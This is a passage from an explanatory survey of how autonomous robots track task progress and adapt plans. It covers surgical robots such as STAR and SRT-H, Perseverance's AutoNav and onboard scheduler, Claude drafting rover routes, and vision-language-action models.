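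That count is three years old, but hospitals have not changed much since. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, write that AI still mainly helps clinicians without fundamentally altering what they do. (Some reviews, such as *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, class most commercial systems as level 0. They use a scale on which copying a surgeon's hands counts as no autonomy.)

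Several research robots have carried out a series of steps on their own, so they can't rely on the surgeon in the same way to track the stage of the task.

### What a single view leaves out

During a gallbladder removal, the surgeon closes a tube with three clips, two at the bottom and one at the top, and then cuts between the lower two and the upper one. Suppose the camera shows the clip applier moving away from the tube, with its shaft hiding the clips. The surgeon may have just placed the first, second or third clip. The surgeon should cut only after the third, because before that one of the cut ends would be open.

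Bayes' rule shows why better image recognition would not help here:

P(stage | picture) ∝ P(picture | stage) × P(stage)

If the picture is equally likely at all three stages, the middle term is the same for each, and the picture doesn't change the probabilities. To tell the stages apart, the robot needs information about what happened earlier, which it can get by remembering earlier pictures, keeping count of its own actions or asking a person.

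In surgical phase recognition, software analyzes the video of an operation and assigns each moment to a phase from a preset list, usually one that surgeons have agreed on. Keeping count is simpler, and an earlier robot relied on it.

### STAR and the planned sequence

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, stitches two ends of intestine together. Axel Krieger, a roboticist at Johns Hopkins University, and his colleagues published its results in live pigs in 2022. People first put markers on the tissue that show up in near-infrared light. An endoscope, a camera that looks inside the body, locates the markers and measures the tissue's surface in three dimensions. Software then plans where each stitch should go. According to *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, a person has to approve the plan before the robot carries it out.

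STAR follows its plan with a hand-written state machine, a list of states with a rule for leaving each one. The program's current state therefore always records its stage in the plan. After finishing the seventh stitch, it moves on to the eighth, whatever the camera shows.

Counting a surgical robot's actions may not show how far an operation has got, because an action may not have had its intended effect. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that STAR spaced its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons in a trial on four pigs. But it placed only about 66% of stitches correctly at the first attempt in live animals, according to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*. At that rate, if misses were independent, a row of ten stitches would all be placed correctly at the first attempt in only about one operation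 in 60. Someone or something therefore has to check each stitch before it is counted.

*SurgAM* (2026) argues more broadly that robots that track markers or match the anatomy to a plan typically lack a deep understanding of the tissue itself, so they can fail when it changes shape unexpectedly. STAR's record of the operation was accurate as long as the intestine behaved as the plan assumed.

### SRT-H and instructions in words

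Krieger's next robot works without markers and identifies the stage of the operation from video. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, tested it on the clipping and cutting part of gallbladder removal, using pig organs outside the body. Krieger said on Science Friday (*A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself*, 2025) that this is one of three large parts of the operation, along with freeing the gallbladder from the liver and taking it out.

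The team divided the work into 17 tasks. The robot first grasps the gallbladder. It then places three clips on the left-hand tube and cuts the tube, returning to a home position after each clip and after the cut. It repeats these eight tasks on the right-hand tube.

Two networks share the control. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes how they work together:

- Every three seconds, the high-level network takes in the five most recent endoscope images. It produces the next step in words, such as "place second clip on left tube", along with a corrective instruction and a flag for whether a correction is needed.
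- The flag selects one of the two instructions. The low-level network combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and two cameras on the robot's wrists, and generates about two seconds of movement.

Corrections depend on training data that shows how to recover from mistakes. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig organs, about 20 hours in all. In roughly 5,000 of them, the demonstrator began with an instrument in the wrong place, as if something had gone wrong, and showed how to recover. Two research assistants without clinical jobs, trained by a surgical resident, recorded the data, although Krieger has described the robot as learning from expert surgeons. One of the assistants recorded 31 of the 34 organs, so the robot may have learned largely one person's technique.

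The robot completed all 17 tasks on each of eight test organs, none of which had been used in its training. Eight successes are too few to establish a low failure rate. The high-level network chose the right next step 97% of the time and the right correction 70% of the time. In a five-minute operation, it would have to choose the next step about 100 times. If errors were independent and a single wrong choice ruined the operation, 97% accuracy would lead to success in only about one operation in 20.

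Since all eight succeeded, most wrong choices were presumably harmless, perhaps because the robot received a new instruction three seconds later. Telling the robot to return to the home position too early wastes a little time, but telling it to cut too early could cause damage that no later instruction would undo. Accuracy just before each cut therefore matters far more than average accuracy.

The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) shows the robot recovering from mistakes. In one video, the clip applier closes in on both tubes at once until the high-level network redirects it to one. In others, the robot overshoots a tube or misses the gallbladder and tries again. A robot that only counted its actions would have moved on to the next step after a miss.

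To find out which parts of the design mattered, the team ran ablations, comparing the full system with four altered versions. Three versions each lacked one part, either the corrective instructions, the wrist cameras or the high-level network's extra training on corrections made during trial runs. The fourth replaced the two levels with a single network. According to the project page, the two-level design improved recovery from bad positions. One would expect this, because a single network has to work out the stage of the operation and the movement together.

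The comparison with a human involved only one expert surgeon, who worked on the same organs with instruments that the team had altered to make the motions of clipping and cutting without doing either. The robot moved less and more smoothly than the surgeon but took about 41% longer. Krieger said the team ran it slowly so that someone could step in. The comparison is evidence about how the robot moves, but it can't show whose clips would have held, because nobody clipped or cut anything.

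### The Hong Kong system

Long and colleagues, a team in Hong Kong, instead trained their policies by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the policies tried movements and received a reward for useful ones. Their paper appeared in the same 2025 issue of *Science Robotics* as SRT-H. According to Yee and colleagues, the policies then did three assistive tasks in a live animal: holding tissue aside, picking up gauze and placing a clip. None of the tasks involved cutting with electric current.

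A simulator, like the synthetic video that helps to train object trackers, provides a record of the true state. But simulated tissue may not bend and tear as real tissue does, so policies trained in simulation often transfer badly to real tissue. The Hong Kong tasks were also less demanding than SRT-H's sequence. A robot that picks up gauze on request has to tell when the gauze is in its gripper, but someone else can decide when it is needed.

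### Three appendixes in Seoul

In September 2026, Yee and colleagues, mostly at Seoul National University and its hospital, reported a learned policy that removed the appendix from live rabbits. To their knowledge, it was the first to activate an electrosurgical tool, which cuts tissue with an electric current, in a living animal.

The team collected the training data without a robot. A surgeon operated with ordinary hand-held instruments, each carrying a small device that recorded its angle, its depth in the body and how far its jaws were open. After filtering, the team had 849 demonstrations from four live rabbits, lasting 135 minutes in total. In most of them the surgeon only rehearsed the cut, pressing the pedal with no current. The surgeon divided each animal's appendix once, at the end, so the data contain at most four real cuts.

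Timing errors in this data could make a policy trained on it much worse. In an earlier version of the device, the depth reading lagged about a third of a second behind the angle, so the recordings showed an instrument turning before it moved in. In a simulator, a policy trained on the uncorrected data lifted the appendix safely in 19% of runs, compared with 81% for one trained on the corrected data. Yet the first policy had matched the recorded movements slightly better. The team concluded that such matching was a poor guide to how a policy would behave, and compared 31 designs by running them in the simulator.

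#### What fits into 0.2 seconds

The chosen policy takes as input two moments 0.2 seconds apart. At the robot's speed limit of 50 millimetres a second, an instrument moves at most a centimetre in that time. Suppose the grasper is holding the appendix and both arms are still. The grasper may have just closed and should now lift, or it may have finished lifting and the other arm should come in to cut. The policy's input covers too little time to include the closing or the lifting.

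The team also withheld the jaw opening from the policy, because when the policy had that reading, it learned that a closed jaw should keep closing. This is a common problem in imitation learning. In the recordings, a closed jaw nearly always stays closed for the next tenth of a second, so the policy can easily predict the jaw's next state by copying its current one.

Because the policy had no information about the past, it received the current phase as a separate input: approach to grasp, lift, approach to cut, or cut. A second network was meant to predict the phase from a longer stretch of video. When given the true phase in the simulator, the policy lifted the appendix, reached the right spot and closed the jaws there without a safety violation in 13 of 16 runs. It succeeded in six runs when the phase came from a predictor trained on simulator images, and in four when the predictor was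 trained on the surgeon's video.

An incorrect phase may have done more harm than a vague one would have. When the team removed the phase input from a weaker network, its progress didn't get worse, and they concluded that the input matters mainly because an incorrect phase ruins performance. But that network completed only one or two of 16 runs with or without the input, so it had little progress to lose. The result doesn't show that the better network could have worked without the phase input.

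#### A predictor that could not go back

On a rabbit cadaver, the predictor reached the final phase after a median of 10.6 seconds and stayed there. The team attributes this to images unlike those in the predictor's training data. Because the phases come in a fixed order, the predictor was designed so that its output could only advance. This probably made the problem worse, since it could not undo a false step forward. If a predictor like this made five decisions a second and wrongly jumped ahead once in 100 decisions, it would have about a 40% chance of at least one false jump within ten seconds.

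When the policy operated on four new live rabbits, all on one day, the surgeon therefore selected the phase by pressing a key. The surgeon also placed the instruments before handing over control and could take it back at any moment. In three of the animals, the policy went from the first approach to the finished cut in 34, 17 and 15 seconds, without the surgeon touching the instruments.

In the fourth operation, the left arm started with its joints in an awkward configuration. A controller that enforces the joints' limits stopped the arm before the policy had acted on any tissue, and the surgeon finished by hand. Because the failure came from the set-up, it doesn't show how the policy would have handled the fourth appendix. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

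The predictor matched the surgeon's choice of phase on only 24.6% of the steps under policy control, about the same as picking one of the four phases at random (25%). Yee and colleagues blame the endoscope, which differed from the one in the training recordings, and note that phase recognition is known to become less accurate when software moves between hospitals.

The policy that moved the instruments used pictures from the same endoscope and still worked. A change of camera can evidently leave a robot's movements good while its estimate of the stage becomes worthless, and a surgeon watching the arms might not notice. (The timing signals that accompanied the phase still came from the failing predictor, so the policy could tolerate errors in those.)

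#### Five gates before the current

The policy could request current, but five conditions had to hold before the instrument fired:

- The strength of the request was above a threshold.
- The policy made the request twice in a row.
- The jaws of the cutting instrument were closed.
- The electrosurgery system was armed.
- The operator's safety switch allowed it.

The second condition works like the ECSS rule against triggering a spacecraft's alarm on a single reading. It filters out a momentary flicker, but two successive images look almost the same, so a mistake about the anatomy would probably appear in both. The third prevents firing with open jaws, and the jaws were closed in all 108 samples recorded while the current was on. None of the first four conditions establishes what is between the jaws or whether it is time to cut. The surgeon made those judgements by choosing the phase and supervising.

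### Breathing, bleeding and unusual anatomy

Researchers have partly solved the problem of operating on a living body that moves. *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (2021), an early account of the STAR trials, explains that the intestine hung from stitches through the abdominal wall and shifted with each breath. STAR coped with this in live pigs. The rabbits were breathing too, and the robot's instruments stayed within 0.84 millimetres of the points where they entered the body. Breathing under anaesthesia is regular, so it is easier to predict than most disturbances. Even so, *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* predicts that breathing will delay autonomous robots in the chest, where the lungs and great vessels are close to the instruments.

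Bleeding is harder to handle because it changes which step comes next. If an artery starts to bleed during clipping, the surgeon has to stop, clear the view, find the source and close it before going back to the clips. SRT-H's 17 tasks don't include controlling a bleed, and its corrections are movements such as shifting an arm to the right. The rabbit system can only move forwards through its four phases. Unless a separate failure detector called the surgeon, either system would have to treat a bleed as part of one of its existing tasks or phases.

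The SRT-H team tested the robot with red dye on the tissue, and it performed well even though its training data had no such images. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* also mentions policies that work with blood present. These results suggest that a red surface need not confuse a robot's vision. Unlike bleeding, though, dye doesn't well up again after the robot wipes it away, and ignoring it doesn't harm the animal.

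In July 2026, a surgeon removed the gallbladders of two live pigs by controlling a humanoid robot's arms from a console (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026, *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*). The surgeon made all the decisions. In the second operation, some bile leaked and the liver bled, and the team dealt with both using suction and heat. Breathing and a slow drift of the base kept shifting the robot's estimate of where the instruments entered the body. The team had to position or recalibrate the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second.

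UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* acknowledges that this made the operations much slower than with existing surgical robots. It describes one operation as the work of two humanoids side by side, but also says that the second humanoid helped only briefly and that people did most of the assisting. Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026) had tested a humanoid in a similar way in *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*, and state that the operator met the cognitive demands "for now". Both studies provide evidence about arms and cameras, but almost none about whether a robot could follow an operation.

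Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the pig organs from SRT-H's training data because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that branched or crossed the bile duct. Before recording, people dissected the remaining organs until the duct and artery were clearly visible, and a third robot arm held the organ still. The test organs presumably went through similar preparation. Surgeons can't exclude patients with unusual anatomy. If people varied as much as these pigs, a robot that failed on all such patients would fail in about one operation in ten.

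SRT-H's task instructions refer to a "left tube" and a "right tube", which are typically the duct and the artery. If the two cross, left and right no longer identify them. Telling them apart is one of the most important judgements in this operation, because cutting the wrong duct can injure a patient for life. For SRT-H, people had made that judgement easy or unnecessary before the robot started.

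### Krieger's claim

When Johns Hopkins announced SRT-H, Krieger said the work moves surgery towards robots that "truly understand surgical procedures". In Healthcare in Europe's version of the announcement, *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*, Krieger compares STAR to a car on a carefully mapped route and SRT-H to one that can handle "any road, in any condition".

There is a reasonable case that SRT-H partly knows how far an operation has got. Using ordinary video of organs it had not seen before, it identified which of 17 steps came next and detected when a step had failed, without markers or anyone pressing a key. These abilities are the main parts of knowing the stage of a task, the fourth of the six capacities. Its recoveries are better evidence than its eight successes, because a robot replaying a memorised sequence would not have gone back for a missed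 clip.

But across these studies, the only robot to recognise its stage from pictures did so outside the body.

| System | What supplied the stage | Tissue | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | Its own planned sequence | Live pigs | Marked the tissue, approved the plan |
| SRT-H | A network watching the endoscope | Pig organs outside the body | Dissected the organ, loaded clips, changed tools |
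| Rabbit appendectomy | A surgeon's key presses | Live rabbits | Placed the instruments, chose each phase |
| Humanoids | The surgeon at the console | Live pigs | Controlled every movement |

SRT-H might not fail as the Seoul predictor did, because it uses a different network and had about nine times as much training video. But all of SRT-H's data came from one model of robot with one type of endoscope, so its results don't show whether it would still work after the change that made the predictor fail.

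SRT-H also always followed the same order. A network can do well on such a sequence by using fairly shallow cues, such as how many clips are visible and which tool is on the arm. These cues are sensible to use, and surgeons use them too. But a surgeon also knows that the clips keep the tube closed after the cut, and would act on that knowledge if something unplanned happened.

An experimenter could test for the difference by removing the first clip while the robot is placing the third. A network that has learned only the order of the steps will probably go on to cut, while one that has learned what the clips are for, or at least that three must be in place, should go back and replace the missing one. The experimenter could also start the robot halfway through the operation, or give it an organ with crossed tubes and see whether it stops. A failed operation alone doesn't show whether the robot's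 grip slipped or it lost its place. *SurgVLA-Bench* (2026) has begun to test some of these skills separately, with one level of tasks for precise movement, another for picking the right target among distractors and a third for sequences of several steps.

On present evidence, SRT-H can follow one well-prepared part of one operation and correct small mistakes in it. That is a real advance on STAR, but "any road, in any condition" describes an ability nobody has tested. Krieger was more careful in a November 2025 interview with Medical Design Briefs, naming reliability across thousands of cases and varied anatomies as the main remaining problem and testing on live animals as the next step.

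## Changing the plan to fit conditions: Mars rovers

The surgical robot SRT-H could always follow the same order of steps because people had prepared each organ for it, but nobody can prepare the ground for a Mars rover. The people who write the rover's instructions work from images that may be hours old, so the rover has to adjust the plan when the ground, the temperature or the state of its battery differs from what they expected.

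Signal delay is part of the reason. Mars is 225 million kilometres away on average (JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026), so a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes each way. At its usual driving pace, Perseverance would cover nearly 40 metres between sending a picture and receiving a reply. It could stop and wait every few metres, but chances to communicate are also limited. The team therefore has to send instructions for one or more Martian days, or sols, at a time (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*, 2022).

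People on Earth still choose which rocks to study, rank the day's activities and set waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. The rover plans its route between waypoints and, within limits, schedules each activity.

### Steering by height map

Perseverance's driving software, AutoNav, starts with pairs of images from two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby rock appears in clearly different places in the two images, while a distant one hardly shifts. If the cameras are b metres apart, their focal length is f pixels and the rock shifts by d pixels, its distance is

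Z = f × b / d

For example, if b is 0.4 metres and f is 1,000 pixels, a rock 10 metres away shifts by 40 pixels. A quarter-pixel error changes the calculated distance by about 6 centimetres. At 40 metres, the same error changes it by about a metre, which is one reason AutoNav can't plan far ahead.

The software combines many such distances into a height map of the ground. It then ranks possible paths across the map by factors such as travel time and roughness, according to Robotics Center's *Perseverance smashes autonomous driving record on Mars* (2026). Only the top few go through a slower check called approximate clearance estimation. It predicts how the wheels could sit on the ground along each path, and rules out any path where the rover might tilt too far or scrape its underside on a rock. The rover follows the best path that passes and repeats the process with new images as it drives.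 The rover's team calls this "thinking while driving", according to CBS News' *Perseverance Mars rover sets new driving record on surface of another world*.

AutoNav could fit its path to the terrain, but people set the limits for the check and had to work out when a limit needed changing. A limit that is too strict can stop AutoNav from driving in places the rover could cross. At landing, the maximum tilt was 16 degrees, based on how a test rover performed in pure sand dunes. That was fine for the crater floor, but *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoNav could not drive at all between 20 March and 24 May 2024, because the ground was too steep, too rocky or both. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) reports that the team has since raised the limit to 24 degrees after running thousands of simulations.

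### Ground that gives way

A height map records the shape of the ground but not whether it will bear weight, so a smooth patch of loose sand looks like an ideal place to drive. An earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in soft sand in 2009 and eventually lost power after months of failed efforts to free it, as Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* recounts. AutoNav still doesn't detect sand on its own, according to NASA, so people mark sandy areas on the rover's map as keep-out zones.

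People can misjudge sand too. In autumn 2024, Perseverance began climbing out of Jezero Crater by a slope of 15 to 20 degrees called Summerland Trail. The route planners expected an easy drive because the surface looked much like ground that Perseverance and Curiosity, NASA's other working Mars rover, had crossed before. But it was so loose that drive after drive ended early. The planners eventually noticed rocks poking out on the northern side, where the wheels might grip better, and got the rover there by driving across the slope and sometimes backwards.

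The rover can detect loose ground once it is already driving on it. By tracking features from one image to the next, as the Ingenuity helicopter did, it measures how far it has really moved and compares that with how far its wheels have turned:

slip = 1 − (distance moved / distance the wheels turned)

At a slip of 94%, ten metres of wheel rotation moves the rover 60 centimetres. The rover stops if slip exceeds a limit. A single low limit would halt it on slopes where some slipping is normal, so the team added tables of expected slip, which let AutoNav continue when slip is above 50%.

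This safeguard needs visible features. Maimone and colleagues describe a 75-metre stretch near the top of the climb that had so few of them that tracking failed 34 times. The stretch made up less than 0.2% of the distance driven but produced 42% of the mission's tracking failures to that point, and two drives stopped early. For the third drive, the planners switched off the usual protection and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. They knew from the design that the rover could free itself after turning its wheels that far without progress, and the ground there had proved firm. The rover had a rule for stopping when tracking failed, but it could not work out that the rule was too strict for this ground.

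### How much of the driving is autonomous

On 11 October 2026, Perseverance reached 45.22 kilometres, the longest distance any vehicle has driven on another world. Gough (2026), in *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*, reports that AutoNav did about 90% of the driving, compared with about 5% for Spirit and Opportunity.

Maimone and colleagues also give a figure of over 90%, but their breakdown of the first 42.3 kilometres shows the rover choosing its own way around obstacles for only 75% of the distance. For another 23%, it followed a path sent from Earth. Punto Informatico's *Perseverance* describes the 90% as distance on which AutoNav assessed the terrain, so the figure probably includes some drives where the rover mapped hazards while following a path that people had fixed. The 75% is therefore the better measure of how often the rover decided where to go. On its longest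 day of driving, 19 June 2025, it covered 411.7 metres, and AutoNav chose the path for 403 of them.

The rover's estimate of its position also becomes less certain on longer drives, and people used to correct it by matching the rover's pictures to orbital maps. In February 2026, the rover did the matching itself after a 159-metre drive. The processor it used isn't hardened against radiation and has faulty memory, so the software accepts a position only if two runs agree to within about 10 centimetres. The first run failed, and the next two gave identical positions.

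### Rescheduling the day

Until October 2023, Perseverance did most activities at fixed times. Planners could not predict exactly how long each one would take, so they allowed enough extra time that overruns would cancel later activities in fewer than one plan in 100. When an activity finished early, the rover sat idle. On Curiosity, which worked the same way, activities ended more than 20% early on average, according to Gaines and colleagues.

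Waiting also uses energy, because the rover drains its battery whenever it is awake. It naps during the day to recharge. Motors and instruments must be warm before use, and warming them takes longer in the morning cold. If a planner on Earth expects a colder day than the rover gets, the plan will include heating the rover doesn't need.

The On Board Planner, in use since 5 October 2023, makes these timing decisions on the rover. It uses the actual durations of activities, the battery charge and the measured temperatures. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that the planner makes a new schedule when a plan starts, the rover wakes, an activity fails, or an activity ends early or late by more than a set amount. A timer also triggers it about once an hour while the rover is awake.

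It takes the activities in order of priority and puts each one through the same steps:

- Find the times that satisfy the activity's own constraints, such as a deadline for starting a drive.
- Add any heating needed before and during the activity.
- Check that the rover can be awake for it without running the battery too low.
- Accept the activity if all of this works, and otherwise leave it out.

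The planner can't break these constraints to get more science done. However valuable a drive is, it can't start with cold motors or use energy that the battery must keep. The team on Earth also has to protect some activities from delays earlier in the day. If imaging could run long enough to push a drive past its latest start time, the team sets a time at which imaging must end.

Once the planner has placed an activity, it doesn't move or delete that activity during the same round of scheduling. This saves computing time but can produce a worse schedule. Suppose the planner has placed a drive at noon, and a lower-priority observation needs the noon light. It will leave out the observation, even if the drive could just as well have started at two. The people who set the priorities therefore have to think about the order in which the planner will consider the activities.

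By December 2025, the planner had run the rover for more than 700 sols, revising the schedule an average of 16 times a day, according to Chien (2026) in *Trusted AI on Mars*. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) write in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that the rover has "reduced its idle time significantly". Science productivity has risen by more than 10%, according to the paper covered in Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026).

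That figure is plausible. If activities end 20% early and the rover could reuse all of that time, it could do 25% more. It can't reuse all of it, because the saved time may come when the battery is low. An earlier, informal analysis in Chien's 2025 talk found that optional activities, which run only if time and energy are left over, had added about 7.7% to the planned ones, and that 96% of them ran successfully. Chien thought it more valuable that the rover often finished with energy to spare and so needed fewer days set aside for recharging. Any such figure is partly an estimate, because nobody can observe what the rover would have done on the same days with fixed times.

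### An earlier planner that got stuck

Software had planned a spacecraft's activities in deep space long before this. In 1999, NASA's Remote Agent controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for two periods totalling about 48 hours. Controllers gave it goals, and its planner turned them into a schedule of engineering tasks, such as taking pictures for navigation. A second program, the executive, carried out the schedule.

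During the first period, the executive stopped partway through a plan because two of its processes had deadlocked, each waiting for the other. One process would check whether anything had changed and, if not, sleep until a signal woke it. In flight, the signal arrived between the check and the sleep, so the process missed it and kept waiting. The timing was so unlikely that ground tests had never produced it, although NASA researchers had earlier found the same kind of error in another part of the executive by analysing the code mathematically. The team restarted the experiment and met its remaining goals.

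The failure shows that a system can choose a suitable plan and still be unable to carry it out, for reasons unrelated to its surroundings.

Perseverance's team took some precautions of this kind. Chien describes a proof that the scheduler always finishes. It relies on each part of the calculation having a limit on how long it can run. To guarantee this, the team replaced the calculation of heating times with a table. The proof doesn't rule out a deadlock between the scheduler and other programs, so the team had to test for that. But every change of schedule creates new possible sequences, far too many to test. The team concentrated on testing individual functions, replayed real plans from earlier in the mission, and tried basic capabilities on Mars three times in mid-2023 before handing over control. By September 2025, no fault had forced a return to fixed times.

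### Two drives planned by Claude

Even with AutoNav and the On Board Planner, people plan the rover's overall route. For the drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, JPL had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, write the first draft of the routes. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude analysed images from orbit, built a path out of ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its draft. It also wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. JPL adds that Claude used slope data and identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples.

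| Contributor | What it worked from | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Orbital images, slope data, JPL's driving experience | Drafted the waypoints and commands |
| JPL's drivers | The draft and pictures from the ground | Made minor changes |
| Simulated copy of the rover | The commands | Predicted the rover's positions and possible hazards, covering over 500,000 variables |
| AutoNav | The rover's cameras during the drive | Steered around obstacles between waypoints |

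In one of their changes, the drivers divided the route through a narrow corridor more finely than Claude had, after ground-level pictures gave them a clearer view of the sand ripples on both sides. According to Anthropic, Claude had not received those pictures. JPL writes that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, but Anthropic is probably right on this point, since its account is more specific and less flattering to its own product. JPL also writes that the AI created the route without human planners' input, which is true of the draft but not of the route sent to Mars.

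The rover's safe arrival is therefore weak evidence about Claude's judgement. AutoNav would have steered around many rocks in its path, and the drivers had dealt with the worst of the sand. Experienced drivers found little to change, which is more informative. JPL's engineers estimate that the method could halve the time they spend planning routes, which would be useful even if they still checked every one.

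Summerland Trail would be a harder test. JPL could give the model only the information available before that climb and compare its route with the one people chose. People with years of experience misjudged the surface, so the model might well make the same mistake. If it noticed the rocks on the northern side and preferred them, it would have judged the terrain better than those people did, which two successful drives can't show. In October 2026, Verma wrote that the team was still exploring generative AI for planning longer routes.

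### Choosing targets

Some rover software also selects what to study. Curiosity's AEGIS program looks for rocks in a camera image, ranks them by features that scientists have specified in advance, and points a laser at the best one. The laser vaporises a tiny spot, producing light that scientists can use to tell what the rock is made of. They mostly use AEGIS just after a drive, before they have seen images of the new surroundings.

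AEGIS proved useful in spring 2026, when data didn't arrive in time for a planning session and the team didn't know exactly where the rover was. The team added two AEGIS observations to the plan instead of leaving the laser unused (Schwenzer, 2026, *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4852–4858*). That week, AEGIS chose three of the laser's targets and people chose four. On Perseverance, an X-ray instrument called PIXL can similarly spend longer on a spot whose chemistry matches what scientists are looking for.

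Both programs respond to what is in front of the rover, which a fixed list of targets could not do. But they look for things that people described beforehand, so a strange rock that meets none of the criteria could rank below an ordinary rock that meets them.

### Giving up on a goal

Perseverance's software can abandon an action. AutoNav rejects paths, the slip check ends drives, and the On Board Planner drops activities that no longer fit. But people have decided when a goal isn't worth any more effort. At Midtoya, scientists wanted to reach some bedrock, but the rover slipped by more than 94% on sandy slopes of about 20 degrees. The software could register the slip, but it was the science team that weighed the bedrock against everything else the rover could be doing and chose to move on.

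Sometimes people hold the rover back from a goal that is easy to reach. In August 2026, the rover was about 200 metres short of the distance record, which it could have covered in a single AutoNav drive. It took two more months because the team had found interesting rocks and wanted to study them first. People also get such decisions wrong. In March 2025, scientists were so keen on one rock that the team tried to grind it even though its surface was rougher than the guidelines allowed. The attempt failed because the drill slipped.

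A machine could do some of this weighing if it had values and probabilities to work with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bedrock is worth 10 points, that the rover has a 10% chance of reaching it in five sols, and that each sol spent elsewhere is worth 1 point. Over those five sols, carrying on is worth an average of 1 point and leaving is worth 5, so the rover should leave. Gaines and colleagues expect that a lander on Jupiter's moon Europa would need to reason like this. The lander would have only enough energy for about 30 days and would be out of contact for at least half of that time, so it could not wait for scientists to decide whether to keep digging.

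The slip measurements could help the machine estimate the 10%. The 10 points are harder to estimate, because the value of a rock depends on what scientists already have and what they hope to learn, and it can change suddenly. In spring 2025, with eight sample tubes left, Perseverance's team developed a way to empty a tube that already held a core, in case a better rock turned up. People still have to decide which rock is better before the software can carry out the swap.

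## What large vision-language models add to robots

Curiosity's AEGIS program can only look for rocks that match descriptions scientists wrote in advance. A network trained on text and pictures from the internet has information about far more things than any team could list, and roboticists have spent several years trying to use it. In April 2022, Google researchers released SayCan, which used a language model to break a request into small steps. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* gives the example of cleaning up a spill, where the model could infer that the robot first needed a rag and that a placemat would be a poor substitute. Newer models also generate the robot's movements.

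### From pictures and words to movement

A vision-language-action model usually starts as a network that takes in pictures and text and predicts more text. It cuts each camera image into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Words also become tokens, as do the robot's joint angles in many designs. The network then combines information across all the tokens, so the word "mug" affects how it processes the patches showing a mug.

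Engineers then train the network on robot demonstrations so that it outputs movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and produced the step numbers as if they were words. Physical Intelligence's π0 (2024) instead generates a block of 50 commands at once, enough for one second at its fastest rate. It starts with random numbers for the whole block A and improves them about ten times:

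A ← A + 0.1 × v(A, tokens)

Here v is the correction the network has learned to make. During training, engineers mix random noise into recorded movements, and the network learns which direction leads back to the recording. Starting from random noise lets it settle on one of several good movements. A network that only minimised its average error might average them and reach for the gap between two mugs.

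If the robot carries out a full second of movement from one block before using a new picture, it can't respond to a hand that reaches in halfway through. Designers can replace the block sooner, but only as fast as the network can compute the next one.

Pretraining on text and images helps because robot demonstrations are scarce. Suppose a robot has learned to throw away cans but has never handled a crushed juice carton. The pretrained network already represents both as rubbish, so the movement may carry over. RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 32% for a predecessor without this pretraining. RT-2's robot training also included internet data, partly to keep the network from losing what it had learned earlier. But web pages contain little about how hard to grip a carton, so the robot still has to learn that from experience or demonstrations.

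### Comparing imagined outcomes

A vision-language-action model can choose a movement without predicting where it will lead. With a trained world model, a robot can compare possible movements first. Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) shows how this works on a robot arm with a picture of the goal:

- The planner proposes several hundred movements.
- The world model predicts the result of each one, as a compressed description of the scene.
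- The planner measures how far each prediction is from the goal, proposes new movements close to the best ones, and repeats the process.
- The arm makes the winning movement, takes a new picture and starts again.

The model learned from more than a million hours of internet video, then about 62 hours of robot recordings. In two laboratories absent from its training data, it picked up objects and put them down elsewhere in 65 to 80% of attempts. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan, compared with four minutes for a rival model that generates video. The team had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

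When a planner searches through many movements, it can choose one because the world model mispredicted its result. Suppose all 800 proposed movements would knock over a glass, but the model wrongly predicts a safe result for 1% of them. The planner will choose one of the eight or so that look safe. The robot therefore needs something besides the predicted score to tell whether a movement is good or the prediction is wrong.

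### Sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz

The best recent result from a working factory comes from Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable. Google DeepMind tested it with Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the robot took loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle required, succeeding 96% of the time.

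IT之家's *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型* reports that a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The surgical robot SRT-H also divided its work between two networks.

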